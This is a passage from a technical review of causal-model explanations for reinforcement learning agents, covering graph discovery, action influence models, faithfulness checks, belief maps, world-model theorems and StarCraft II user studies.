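The threshold $\eta$ for an independence test controls how many arrows the graph has. A smaller $\eta$ gives a sparser graph, which is easier to read but may predict less accurately. Yu and colleagues used 0.05 to explain the lander with continuous throttles, but 0.4 when training an agent in the same environment.

If $\eta$ works like an ordinary significance level, it is the chance of drawing an arrow where none exists. If 60 of the lander's 90 possible arrows don't exist, a threshold of 0.05 would add about 3 false arrows and a threshold of 0.4 would add about 24. The best graph for training may therefore be poor for explanation.

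Zhang and colleagues estimate the effect instead of testing for independence. For each ordered pair of variables, they fit a model made of many small regression trees and estimate how much a change in the first would change the second, holding the others fixed. They draw an arrow if the middle 95% of the estimates lies entirely above or below zero.

Zhang and colleagues' method took 0.5 seconds for a game with 14 variables, compared with 7.4 seconds for FCI and 20.9 for PC, another standard algorithm. FCI and PC may have to test each pair of variables many times, holding different sets of other variables fixed. Yu and colleagues' faster procedure avoids these repeated tests by using time order, but Zhang and colleagues didn't compare their method with it.

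Their graph also changes with the threshold, and a stricter threshold can remove true arrows as well as false ones. Going from a 90% to a 95% interval removed five arrows in MicroRTS, and three of them reflect how the game works: bases produce workers, workers build barracks, and barracks produce heavy units. Going to 99% removed three more, including both arrows between the agent's heavy and ranged units, which Zhang and colleagues had interpreted as a trade-off in the agent's production.

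The arrows in the two graphs also mean different things. Yu and colleagues include the action in every test, so their graph describes the environment. The MicroRTS graph has no action variables, so an arrow from enemy heavy units to the agent's ranged units could mean that the agent tends to respond to heavy units with ranged ones. That tendency may be useful for describing a strategy, but it isn't a rule of the game.

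### Two barracks for every depot

Suppose the agent in the small game always builds two barracks for each depot before it trains. Every time it trains, $B = 2S$. The true equation, $N = 3S + 2B$, then gives $N = 7S$, but so does any equation $N = aS + bB$ with $a + 2b = 7$. Three of these equations fit the recorded data perfectly but disagree about what would happen if the agent changed its habit:

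| Equation | Marines now ($S=1$, $B=2$) | With another depot | With another barracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $N = 3S + 2B$ | 7 | 10 | 9 |
| $N = 7S$ | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| $N = 3.5B$ | 7 | 7 | 10.5 |

The first two equations favour a depot, while the third favours a barracks, so someone who asks "why a depot rather than a barracks?" could get opposite answers from models that fit the data equally well. More recordings of the same habit wouldn't show which model is right.

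The independence tests make the program wrongly delete the arrows to marines from both barracks and depots. The number of each building determines the number of the other, so once the prediction of marines uses one, the other adds nothing. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) describes the same failure in the PC algorithm, which can delete true arrows when one variable is a function of another.

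This is consistent with the theorem by Yu and colleagues that the arrows are the same whatever policy collected the data, because the theorem assumes faithfulness, which an exact ratio violates. In practice, the ratio will probably be only approximate, and the amount of data the program needs then depends on how often the agent has an extra barracks. Suppose the number of marines typically differs from the equation's prediction by about one. If the agent has an extra barracks on half of its training steps, the program needs about 100 steps to estimate the effect of a barracks with a standard error of 0.2. If the agent has one on only 1% of steps, the program needs about 2,500.

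A program can at least detect the problem. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (2021) reviews several methods with extra tests for variables that determine each other or carry the same information about a third. A program could tell the user that the data don't distinguish depots from barracks, instead of deleting both arrows.

### Exploration and intervention

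The most direct remedy is to change the ratio of depots to barracks. Starting with one depot and two barracks, a tester could have the agent build a third barracks and then train, which gives 9 marines instead of 7. Building a second depot instead gives 10. These results rule out both wrong equations. *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (2025) uses interventions for the same purpose, since passive data can fit several graphs.

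One test of each kind isn't always enough. If $N = \min(8S,\ 5B)$, another barracks adds nothing while the agent is short of depots, so the tester might conclude that barracks don't matter. The tester has to change each variable in several different states.

Random actions provide some of this variety, but they rarely reach the later stages of a game. Wang and colleagues instead reward an exploring agent for finding transitions that a model given every input predicts better than the current causal model does. Such transitions often indicate a missing arrow. With 1.8 million transitions in the robot environment, this policy gave 90.2% accuracy, compared with 89.1% for random choices among the robot's skills, a difference of about six arrows, and 88.9% for an agent rewarded for prediction errors.

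The agent rewarded for prediction errors kept repeating highly random transitions because they stayed hard to predict. *Boosting Efficiency in Task-Agnostic Exploration through Causal Knowledge* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by adding a second reward for data that improve the model's predictions on separate test episodes. The agent earns little of this reward for repeating random transitions, because they produce prediction errors but no lasting improvement in the model.

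A program can learn the arrows of the causal graph from one agent's exploration and use them to explain a different agent, because both act in the same environment. This is useful for explaining a trained agent that rarely varies its actions, although the program still needs a simulator or some other safe place to explore.

One can also intervene on the trained agent. In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) added a small random amount to each of the agent's actions and recorded the total reward. They then learned a model with two variables, the total reward and a single cause that summarises the states and actions of the whole episode. They trained this model to respond to the random changes as the full system does.

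The method showed that an agent that swings a pendulum upright did better clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. Another agent sometimes let the pendulum tip over the top, and the model correctly showed which way to change the torque. In simulated table tennis, the model linked low rewards to swinging the robot's arm forward too early. These findings explain why a policy succeeds or fails overall, but not why the agent chose one action over another. The method also relies on small changes to continuous actions, so it can't show what would happen if an agent built a barracks instead of a depot.

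### Graphs proposed by language models

A language model may have already learned that depots unlock barracks, since players have written a lot about StarCraft II. In *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this idea in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They had Llama 3 8B, a small language model, propose causal links from text descriptions of the game. It correctly proposed that trees lead to wood and wood to a wooden pickaxe, but it also incorrectly proposed that trees lead to stone.

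They then checked the links by intervention. To test the link from trees to wood, they placed trees around a trained agent, had it chop one, and checked whether its amount of wood changed. Their published formula is less convincing. It compares the effect of setting a variable with the effect of observing the same value, and they take a match as proof that there is no causal link. But the two also match when there is a causal link and no common cause. The formula should instead compare setting the variable with leaving it alone.

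The graph was built to help an agent play better, so the evidence on its accuracy is indirect. After a million steps, the full system scored 18.9% on a measure that combines success rates on 22 achievements. Without the checks it scored 14.67%, while an ordinary agent with no language model scored 15.6%. The difference between those two scores is within the variation between runs, so unchecked links gave no benefit here. Stronger language models would probably propose fewer false links, but their suggestions would still need checking in an unfamiliar environment.

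The checks also depend on the agent's skill. Chen and colleagues found that a weak agent early in training couldn't provide accurate feedback. If the agent fails to collect iron, the cause may be its poor play rather than a false link in the graph.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (2025) argues that language models should help speed up the search for a graph but should not determine which arrows it contains, partly because their answers depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) gives them a larger role. It keeps only the links on which a model's repeated answers agree, and lets independence tests override those links. It also warns that language models may have memorised the standard test graphs, so a high score on those graphs may not carry over to a new problem. Memorised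 knowledge is an advantage when explaining a well-known game, provided that the rules haven't changed.

### Designed, learned and mixed graphs

A mixed graph combines a person's or a language model's suggestions with tests on data.

| | Designed | Learned | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior knowledge | Variables, arrows and action labels | Variables and the length of a step | Variables and some of the arrows |
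| Data | Enough to fit the equations | Also enough to separate variables that usually change together | Enough to fit the equations and settle the doubtful arrows |
| Typical error | A forgotten rule, such as depots unlocking barracks | A missing arrow for something the agent rarely tried | A wrong suggestion that the data are too thin to correct |
| Readability | Usually good, since the designer can keep it short | Depends on the threshold and the number of variables | Good if people can see where each arrow came from |

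Neither Yu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues compared their learned graphs with hand-drawn ones, so it isn't clear which would give better explanations in the same game. Drawing the graph by hand is probably easier and more reliable for a small game with published rules. Learning the graph is more attractive when nobody knows the rules or when there are too many possible arrows to consider one by one.

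Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure for choosing the variables in a learned graph. Experts watch recordings and propose variables independently, then discuss disagreements over the same clips and vote. Someone then checks that the program measures each accepted variable correctly on new clips. Explanations can mention only the variables the experts chose, because the data are used only to determine the arrows between them.

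A designer can also require or forbid arrows before the search begins. This is efficient, but a required arrow stays in the graph even if every test gives evidence against it. If the arrow is only strongly suggested, the search can drop it when the data don't support it, which can be a mistake if there is little data. In the marine game, for example, if the search left out a suggested arrow from workers to money, the program could flag the omission and have the agent build more workers to gather data before deciding whether to include the arrow.

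## Checking whether an explanation is true of the agent

An explanation such as "the agent built a depot so that it could train more marines" can fail in several ways. The depot may not lead to more marines. The model may be right about the game but predict that the agent will do something else. Or the model may be right about both, while the agent in fact built the depot because of the time on the game clock. Each failure needs its own check:

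- To find out whether a model predicts the environment, compare the values it predicts with the values that follow.
- To find out whether it predicts the agent, compare the actions it predicts with the actions the agent takes.
- To find out whether it reports what produced a choice, change the supposed cause and see whether the choice changes.

Good results on one check don't imply good results on the others. Someone who knows the rules of chess perfectly may be unable to guess a beginner's next move, and someone who has watched the beginner for years may guess it without knowing the beginner's reason for it.

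### Predicting the agent's next action

Madumal and colleagues tested their models by action prediction accuracy, on the grounds that a model too poor to predict what the agent will do next is of no use to a person. Structural equations predict variables rather than actions, so they needed a rule to get from one to the other:

1. Each equation predicts the next value of its variable from the current state.
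2. The program takes the absolute difference between this prediction and the variable's current value.
3. It finds the equation with the largest difference and predicts the action on that equation's label.

The program predicts the action with the biggest impact, on the assumption that an agent following a good policy will take it. Madumal and colleagues call this an approximation. In the small game, suppose the agent has one depot, two barracks and no marines, and has destroyed nothing. Another depot or barracks would change a count by 1, training would add 7 marines, and attacking without an army would do nothing, so the program predicts "train". But if the designer counts marines in squads of ten, training changes the count by only 0.7, and the program predicts a building instead, even though the game and the agent are the same. Because the program uses the absolute value of each change,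 it also counts a loss of ten units as much as a gain of ten.

The score therefore tests the equations and the rule together, so neither a high nor a low score shows whether the equations are right. The surrogate tree in *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem because it outputs an action directly.

These results come from the two 2020 papers. Each number is the percentage of actions the model predicted correctly over 100 episodes after training. The small tree has at most as many leaves as there are actions, and the large tree has no limit on leaves.

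| Benchmark (variables/actions) | Equations: linear | Equations: tree | Equations: network | Small surrogate tree | Large surrogate tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole (4/2) | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 | 96.8 | 97.1 |
| Mountain Car (3/3) | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 | 88.7 | 86.8 |
| Taxi (4/6) | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 | 82.4 | 86.2 |
| Lunar Lander (8/4) | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 | 72.8 | 72.9 |
| Bipedal Walker (14/4) | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 | 68.0 | 69.3 |
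| StarCraft II (9/4) | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 97.4 | 86.0 |

No regression method is best in every environment. Scores are lowest for the walker, which Madumal and colleagues attribute to its continuous actions. The small surrogate tree beats the best structural equations by 19 percentage points in Mountain Car but by less than one in Lunar Lander. In StarCraft II, the large tree scores 11 points lower than the small one, perhaps because it overfitted to behaviour from early in training that the agent later dropped. The 2022 review *Explainability in reinforcement learning* also identifies poor action prediction as the problem with structural equations.

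The scores are hard to interpret without knowing how often the agent takes each action. If an agent attacks on 90% of its steps, a program that always predicts "attack" scores 90%. Neither paper compares its models with such a baseline, so the 94.7% for StarCraft II may be less impressive than it looks.

The small tree mispredicts the agent's action on about 26 of every 1,000 steps in StarCraft II, but its error rate may be higher on the steps people ask about, which are mostly those where the action surprised them. If someone asks about 50 surprising steps and the tree mispredicts 20 of them, 40% of the answers will be based on a tree that predicted a different action. The program can at least detect these cases by comparing the tree's action with the agent's, and it should report the mismatch.

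*Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains an agent's actions using "influence predictors", models that learn alongside the policy how positive and negative influences bear on each action. To test whether these models agree with the agent, the researchers added up each action's positive influences, subtracted the negative ones and picked the action with the highest total. This matched the agent's choice 83% of the time in certain critical states, where at least one influence was strong. Those states made up at least 20% of the environment. The researchers expected lower accuracy in other states because the agent had spent less of its training there.

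### A good fit with a wrong reason

An equation can fit the recorded data well and still give the wrong reason for an action. Suppose that in the small game each depot supports 8 marines and each barracks produces 4, so the true rule is

$$N = \min(8S,\ 4B)$$

The program has eight recorded training steps. With one depot, the agent trained once with one barracks, twice with two and once with three. With two depots, it trained once with two barracks, twice with four and once with six. Ordinary linear regression on these eight steps gives exactly $N = 3S + 2B$, the equation from the small game. This equation accounts for 87% of the variation in army size.

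The agent now has one depot and two barracks:

| | True number of marines | Predicted number |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 8 | 7 |
| With another depot | 8 | 10 |
| With another barracks | 8 | 9 |
| With both | 12 | 12 |

According to the equation, a depot adds 3 marines and a barracks adds 2, but neither adds any on its own. If someone asks "why not a barracks?", the program will answer that a depot leads to 10 marines and a barracks to only 9. Both numbers are wrong, and so is the claim that one building is better than the other. Building a depot may still be sensible, because the agent gets 4 more marines if it then builds a barracks, but a correct explanation would have to mention the barracks.

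Action prediction would not catch this mistake. If the agent has no marines yet, training has the largest effect of any action under both the true rule and the fitted equation. The regression's errors are more revealing, because it predicts too few marines whenever there are exactly two barracks per depot and too many otherwise, which suggests a limit set by whichever building is scarcer.

### The faithfulness objection

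Correcting the equation would make the explanation true of the game, but not necessarily of the agent. To answer "why a depot?", the program uses the causal graph, the equations, the current state and the action, but not the agent's policy. If we replaced the agent with one that builds a depot whenever the clock shows an even number of minutes, the same model would give an identical answer.

This is the objection that action influence models lack *faithfulness*. (In causal discovery, the word refers to an assumption about data.) The graph contains effects of building a depot, but the phrase "as the goal is to destroy more units" implies that the agent built the depot to bring about those effects.

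*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes a test for whether an agent intended an outcome. The agent intended it if another action would have been just as good for the agent had that action also guaranteed the outcome. For example, suppose a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, and the operation kills him. Even if the patient were certain to die without surgery, withholding it would not be just as good for the robot, so the robot did not intend the death.

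In the small game, building a depot leads to 10 marines and building a barracks leads to 9. If we guarantee 10 marines either way, the barracks becomes just as good, so an agent that builds the depot and cares only about destroyed units intended the extra marine. If the depot also blocks a path, guaranteeing that the barracks would block it too wouldn't make the barracks any better, so blocking the path was a side effect. The test depends on what the agent itself values, and an action influence model contains no information about that.

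Similar problems arise for systems that write out their reasons. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) studies policies that generate a chain of reasoning before they act, such as those that might drive a car. It distinguishes *behavioural* faithfulness, which researchers can assess from recorded reasoning and actions, from *mechanistic* faithfulness, which requires the reasoning to help cause the action. Researchers could test mechanistic faithfulness by replacing "lane keeping" with "turn right" in the reasoning and seeing what the car does. An action influence model can't pass such a test because its explanation plays no part in the agent's decision.

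*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a reason to check explanations even when they sound right. Its language model decides whether to intervene and states what type of intervention is needed. Reinforcement learning raised the agreement between the stated type and the correct one from 0.378 to as much as 0.474, but the paper warns against taking this to mean that the model's reasoning became more faithful. After the model had written its reason, a probe could detect that reason in the network's internal activity, but the probe may only have been picking up the text the model had just produced.

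### What a value function leaves out

A trained value function doesn't determine which future the agent expects, so Yau and colleagues record expected futures in a second table during training. This *belief map* $\mathbf{H}$ has an entry for each state and action, and each entry is itself a table of expected future visits. Its update mirrors Q-learning:

$$\mathbf{H}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbf{H}(s,a) + \alpha\left(\mathbf{1}_{s,a} + \gamma\, \mathbf{H}(s', a^*) - \mathbf{H}(s,a)\right)$$

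Here $\mathbf{1}_{s,a}$ counts one visit to the present state and action, and $a^*$ is the action with the highest value in the next state $s'$. The only difference from the Q-learning update is that a visit replaces a reward. If both tables start at zero, they therefore stay in step, and after every update

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_{\tilde{s},\tilde{a}} \mathbf{H}(s,a)[\tilde{s},\tilde{a}]\; R(\tilde{s},\tilde{a})$$

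In the earlier example with two equally good routes, the belief map shows that one action leads through $s_1$ and the other through $s_2$. Subtracting the map for one action from the map for the other can also help answer a why-not question. In a task where a taxi collects and delivers a passenger, this showed that the agent's best two actions belonged to different but equally good routes. In another state, it showed that the alternative action would have left the taxi stuck in the same place.

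A tabular agent chooses by comparing action values, and the belief map splits those values exactly into the visits and rewards that make them up. The map is therefore tied much more closely to the agent's choice than an action influence model is. It doesn't describe the computation inside the agent, and Yau and colleagues don't claim that it does.

It also means that a faithful explanation can contain a mistake about the world. The blackjack player stopped taking cards too early. A model with the correct odds couldn't explain why, because it would show that another card was the better choice. The belief map can explain it, because it contains the player's mistaken odds.

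A full belief map can be large. For a pole-balancing task with 162 states and two actions, it has $324^2$, or about 105,000, entries. A neural network can approximate the map, but Yau and colleagues warn that the approximation could misrepresent the agent's intention. They suggest recording visits to concepts, such as a pinned piece in chess, instead of states. For StarCraft II, the designer's variables could serve as the concepts, and the map would show whether the value of building a depot came from futures with more marines.

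### Agents that rely on the wrong feature

Agents can also succeed for the wrong reasons. A *spurious* feature correlates with the right one during training but is irrelevant to the task. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, built a small traffic game in which the agent drives behind another car towards a traffic light and can see both the light's colour and what the other car is doing. As long as the other car obeys the light, the agent can ignore the light and copy the car.

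Suppose this agent stops at a red light. An action influence model would explain that stopping avoids the penalty for running the light. This is true of the game, but it isn't the agent's reason. A surrogate tree may also give the wrong reason. A tree that tests the colour of the light and one that tests the movement of the car could both predict every recorded action correctly, so the recordings wouldn't show which test matches the agent's reason.

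ReCCoVER separates the two by intervening on features:

1. It picks out critical states, where the agent's estimated value is higher than in any state it can reach in one step.
2. In each critical state, it sets one feature to a new value and keeps the change if it leads to a state the agent has rarely or never visited.
3. It runs the agent from there for a few steps.
4. It also runs policies that learned the task without certain features.
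5. It flags the state if one of these policies does far better than the agent.

The comparison matters because an intervention may put the new goal out of reach. Every policy would then fail, so the agent's failure would not be evidence about its reasons.

Gajcin and Dusparic deliberately trained a traffic agent to ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER flagged the agent when the light was red but the other car drove on, a situation where the agent followed the car and ran the light. They also trained a taxi agent to rely on a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination. ReCCoVER flagged four of this agent's 16 critical states, all of them drop-offs, one for each possible destination. It flagged none of the pick-up states, where the destination doesn't matter yet. After they retrained both agents to use the right features in those situations, ReCCoVER flagged nothing.

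This shows that the method can find a planted spurious feature, but not how often ordinary training produces one. The method also needs a policy for each combination of features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ combinations. Gajcin and Dusparic kept this manageable by trying only four combinations for the taxi and three for the traffic game, and they worked out by hand which parts of the environment were affected.

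The traffic agent should ignore the other car at a red light, but it needs to watch the car at a green one to avoid a crash, so deleting the spurious feature doesn't always solve the problem. A good explanation would therefore have to correctly identify which feature mattered in the decision it explains.

### Does an explanation have to be faithful?

One reply to the objection is that an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A newcomer who learns that supply depots let a player train more marines has learned something true about StarCraft II, however the agent chose its actions. Madumal and colleagues' explanations also helped people predict what the agent would do next.

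This seems right for teaching someone the game, but not for deciding whether to trust an agent. Someone who believes that the traffic agent stops for red lights will predict it correctly until the car ahead runs a red light. The explanation then fails in the situation where a safety inspector would need it. A designer can reduce the risk by wording explanations as claims about the game, such as "Building a depot makes room for more marines", which a person can check without knowing the agent's purpose.

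The surrogate tree partly connects the explanation to the policy, because it learns from the agent's own choices. If the tree has access to the clock, an agent that builds depots at set times would produce a different tree from one that decides by counting its depots. But the goal in a distal explanation still comes from the designer's graph, and when two features always change together, the tree can pick the one the agent doesn't use.

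### When an agent must have learned a model

The most ambitious reply is that a capable agent must have learned how its environment works, so a correct model of the environment is also a model of what the agent knows. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a version of this. If an agent keeps making good decisions after changes to its environment, its policy contains enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof mixes two changes in varying proportions and finds the point where the agent's best decision switches. The probabilities in the causal model can be calculated from these switching points.

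The conditions are demanding:

- The agent must cope with a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment.
- It knows which change has occurred, but gets no chance to retrain.
- Its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible expected result, must be small. With more regret, weak causal links may be impossible to recover.
- The best decision must depend on the probabilities in the environment.
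- The agent's decision must not affect the environment, as when a doctor only classifies patients by risk.

The last condition excludes Markov decision processes, and therefore every game-playing agent discussed so far. Richens and Everitt expected that they could remove it, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) has since extended the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. The agent must still be robust to distribution shifts, and winning StarCraft II under the ordinary rules doesn't show that it is. To test this, someone might halve the output of every barracks, tell the agent, and see whether it still plays well.

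*General agents contain world models* varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. Its proof uses the agent's choices between goals to infer the probabilities behind its policy. Suppose an attempt to build a barracks succeeds 60% of the time, and we ask the agent to choose between getting at most $k$ successes in ten attempts and getting more than $k$. A good agent will choose "more than 5" over "at most 5", since it has a 63% chance of achieving it. It will also choose "at most 6" over "more than 6", with a 62% chance. The switch between $k = 5$ and $k = 6$ shows that the agent's policy reflects a success rate of roughly 0.6, even if nobody can find that number in its network.

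The theorem bounds the error of such estimates. If $P$ is the true probability, $n$ is the largest number of successive sub-goals the agent can handle and $\delta$ is its failure rate relative to the best possible agent, the error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For $P = 0.6$ and a perfect agent, this is 0.23 with 10 sub-goals and 0.02 with 1,000. The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, where every state can be reached from every other. It doesn't apply to agents that pursue only goals on the next step. The paper proves that such an agent can be optimal without its policy revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

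In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* covers agents that choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires only low average regret over a set of test goals.

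Nayebi also proves a limit that matters for why-not questions. Suppose an attack on the left and an attack on the right each win half the time. In one version of the game, the enemy randomly guards one side, so exactly one of the attacks would win. In another, the enemy is either strong on both sides or weak on both. If the agent attacks on the left and loses, an attack on the right would have won in the first version but not in the second. Each attack has the same chance of winning in both versions, so knowing those chances exactly isn't enough to tell whether the other attack would have won. That requires a structural model that specifies how luck affects both actions at once.

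A why-not answer based on an extracted model should therefore compare the expected outcomes of the two actions before the agent chose, rather than state what would have happened on that occasion. The extracted model also doesn't generally show the direction of an arrow between two variables at the same moment, such as depots and marines in a graph without time steps.

Even when all their conditions hold, the theorems don't answer the faithfulness objection. *General agents contain world models* states that its proof shows the policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. An agent may have learned that depots make room for marines and still build this particular depot without using that knowledge.

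### Changing a cited variable

A more direct check is to change a variable that the explanation cites and see whether the agent changes its action. This takes access to the policy, but usually not to its internal workings. If the explanation of action $a$ cites the variable $X$, the tester replaces its value with $x'$, leaves the rest of the state alone, and computes

$$\Delta_X = \pi(a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid s_{X \leftarrow x'})$$

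Suppose the surrogate tree says the agent built a depot because it had fewer than two. The tester gives the policy the same state but with two depots. If the probability of building a depot falls from 0.9 to 0.1, the explanation passes. If it stays at 0.9, the number of depots made no difference by itself, and the tester can try other variables. If moving the clock from three minutes to six makes the agent train units instead, the clock is a better explanation than the depots. Testing uncited variables is useful even when the cited one passes, because the explanation may have left out something that mattered just as much.

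*STACHE* (2025) searches for such changes systematically. For a given decision, it finds the nearby states in which the agent would do the same thing, and the smallest changes that would make it do something else. A tester could compare these results with the tree's thresholds. If the tree switches at two depots but the agent switches only at four, the explanation "it would have trained with two depots" is false.

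The check can mislead if the altered state is impossible in the game, such as one with two depots but room for only one depot's worth of marines, because a network may behave oddly in states it has never encountered. Changing both numbers together gives a possible state, but then the tester can't tell which one mattered. The check can also miss a cause when another would produce the same action. If an agent attacks when either a scout or a radar reports a weak enemy, changing one report to "strong" has no effect while the other is still "weak". The tester has to change both reports, and then each one with the other held at "strong".

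The check also works better for distal explanations than for those from the original action influence model. A distal explanation cites a current value, such as the number of depots, which the policy receives as input. The original model's explanations cite effects, such as the marines the agent will have later, which aren't inputs to the policy. Changing the current number of marines only tests whether the agent responds to that number. To test whether it built the depot to get more marines, the tester would have to change the game so that depots no longer make room for marines, and train the agent again. If the new agent still builds as many depots, the original agent probably didn't learn to build them because of the extra marines.

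## Testing the explanations on people

Madumal and colleagues ran two experiments to find out whether their explanations help people understand an agent. The first tested action influence models with 120 participants, and the second tested distal explanations with 90.

### The first StarCraft II study

Madumal and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid each $8.50 for about 40 minutes. The participants were 19 to 59 years old and rated their experience of StarCraft II at 2.02 out of 5 on average. The researchers turned away anyone who couldn't identify the agent's actions after some training, and dropped people who rushed or typed gibberish.

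They divided the 120 participants evenly among four conditions:

- **No explanation:** only the video of the game.
- **Relevant variables:** sentences from Khan, Poupart and Black's template about which variable an action is likely to increase, with a graph of states and actions.
- **Causal:** answers from the action influence model, with the relevant part of its graph.
- **Detailed causal:** the same, but with a graph that also included the smaller actions that make up each action.

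Each participant watched five 15-second clips from a game between the agent and the computer's built-in player. For each clip, they could ask any number of "why" and "why not" questions by picking an action from a list. The program had generated the answers in advance. Participants then watched eight new 10-second clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They got 2 points for a correct prediction, 0 for a wrong one and 1 for "I don't know", so the maximum was 16.

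The mean scores were 10.90 for causal explanations, 10.20 for detailed causal ones, 8.97 for relevant variables and 8.53 for no explanation. The differences among the four groups were significant overall (p = 0.003), meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences this large. These are the pairwise comparisons, corrected for the number of pairs:

| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval | p | Effect size |
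|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal vs none | 2.40 | 0.53 to 4.27 | 0.006 | 0.87 |
| Causal vs relevant variables | 1.97 | 0.10 to 3.83 | 0.034 | 0.71 |
| Detailed causal vs none | 1.67 | −0.20 to 3.53 | 0.097 | 0.60 |
| Detailed causal vs relevant variables | 1.23 | −0.63 to 3.10 | 0.316 | 0.44 |
| Causal vs detailed causal | 0.73 | −1.13 to 2.60 | 0.735 | 0.26 |
| Relevant variables vs none | 0.43 | −1.43 to 2.30 | 0.930 | 0.16 |

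The paper gives no effect sizes. The ones here are differences divided by the standard deviation within a group, which must have been about 2.8 points given the width of the intervals.

An effect size of 0.87 is large by the usual conventions, and means that a randomly chosen person from the causal group would outscore one from the no-explanation group about 73% of the time. The causal group predicted about 5.5 out of 8 correctly, and the no-explanation group about 4.2. But only the simpler causal explanations were significantly better than either baseline, and the interval for the comparison between causal explanations and relevant variables has a lower end close to zero.

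Participants rarely answered "I don't know". When the researchers rescored those answers as 0, the group means fell by at most 0.1, which works out to about six such answers out of 960. Participants seem to have chosen between two actions and "I don't know", in which case guessing an action would be right half the time. The no-explanation group was right 53% of the time, so watching the clips may have taught them very little about what the agent would do next.

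### Satisfaction and trust

After each of the first five clips, participants rated the explanations from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire by the psychologist Robert Hoffman and colleagues. Compared with relevant variables, causal explanations scored significantly higher for completeness (by 0.87 points), sufficient detail (1.01) and satisfaction (0.74). Compared with no explanation, they scored significantly higher only for sufficient detail (0.75). Ratings for understanding, which the prediction task was also supposed to measure, didn't differ significantly from either baseline.

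None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly between conditions. Madumal and colleagues suggest that building trust might take more interaction, or that their agent was not a trustworthy player. Higher trust isn't always a good result, because an explanation that helps someone see that an agent plays badly should lower their trust. To find out whether explanations improve trust, a study would need to include both good and bad agents and check whether people trust the good ones more.

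### Three scenarios for distal explanations

For *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers again used Mechanical Turk, but admitted only workers with the site's "master" status and an approval rate of at least 95%. They excluded 16 people for the same kinds of reasons as before, which left 90. These participants had even less experience of StarCraft II, rating it at 1.47 out of 5. The study lasted about 50 minutes and had three scenarios:

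- **Adversarial:** the agent builds a base and an army to destroy the enemy, as in the first study.
- **Rescue:** the agent uses an aircraft to find a missing unit and bring it home, with an armed unit for protection.
- **Collaborative:** the agent and the participant each control one side of a divided map. Together they build a series of structures that leads to an "elite" unit, which the participant then takes to a base.

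Every participant went through all three scenarios, with no explanations in one, causal explanations in another and distal explanations in the third. Each combination of scenario and condition had 30 people. In each scenario, participants watched four clips of about 10 seconds, asked questions, and then predicted the agent's next action in four new clips, choosing from three actions and "I don't know". In the collaborative scenario, they instead said what they would do next themselves, and the correct answer was the action that best helped the agent.

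| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The paper also gives the adversarial score for causal explanations as 50% in one place, but its test results fit 53%.

Distal explanations were significantly better than no explanation in all three scenarios, but significantly better than causal explanations only in the collaborative one (p < 0.001). The difference there was about 1.1 standard deviations, compared with about 0.3 in the adversarial and rescue scenarios. A study needs about 175 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. This one had 30 per group, so its results don't show that distal explanations are no better than causal ones in adversarial or rescue tasks.

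Causal explanations did less well than in the first study. Their advantage over no explanation was significant only in the adversarial scenario, and only in a test that treated all 120 predictions in each group as independent (p = 0.019). Since each person made four of those predictions, the test probably overstates the evidence. A second test, which used one score per person, gave p = 0.056. (Its p-values match a paired test, which is an odd choice because different people saw each type of explanation within a scenario.)

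This study comes closest to replicating the first. Causal explanations raised accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points across the three scenarios, compared with 15 in the first study. Accuracy improved each time, so a modest benefit is plausible, but the same research group ran both studies and there seems to be no independent replication.

Participants' ratings of distal explanations followed a similar pattern. In the collaborative scenario, 40–42% of ratings for distal explanations were a 5, the highest score, compared with 18–23% for causal ones. The difference was significant on all four measures (completeness, sufficient detail, satisfaction and understanding). In the adversarial scenario, it was significant only for sufficient detail. In the rescue scenario, it was not significant on any measure, and causal explanations got slightly more top scores on three of the four, even though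 people predicted better with distal ones. Counting only top scores also ignores other changes, such as a rise from 2 to 4.

The researchers don't know why distal explanations helped so much more in the collaborative task. A likely reason is that this task consists of building things in the right order, so someone who has learned the order of the actions already knows most of what they need. In the adversarial game, the best next action depends more on the state of the battle.

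### Causal content or extra information?

Unlike the baselines, the causal explanations in the first study gave the agent's goal, the chain of effects that led to it, and an answer about the action the participant had expected. Any one of these could have raised the scores. For example, a person who learns that the agent wants to destroy enemy units may predict more attacks without using the causal chain. A baseline with the goal but no chain would have tested this possibility.

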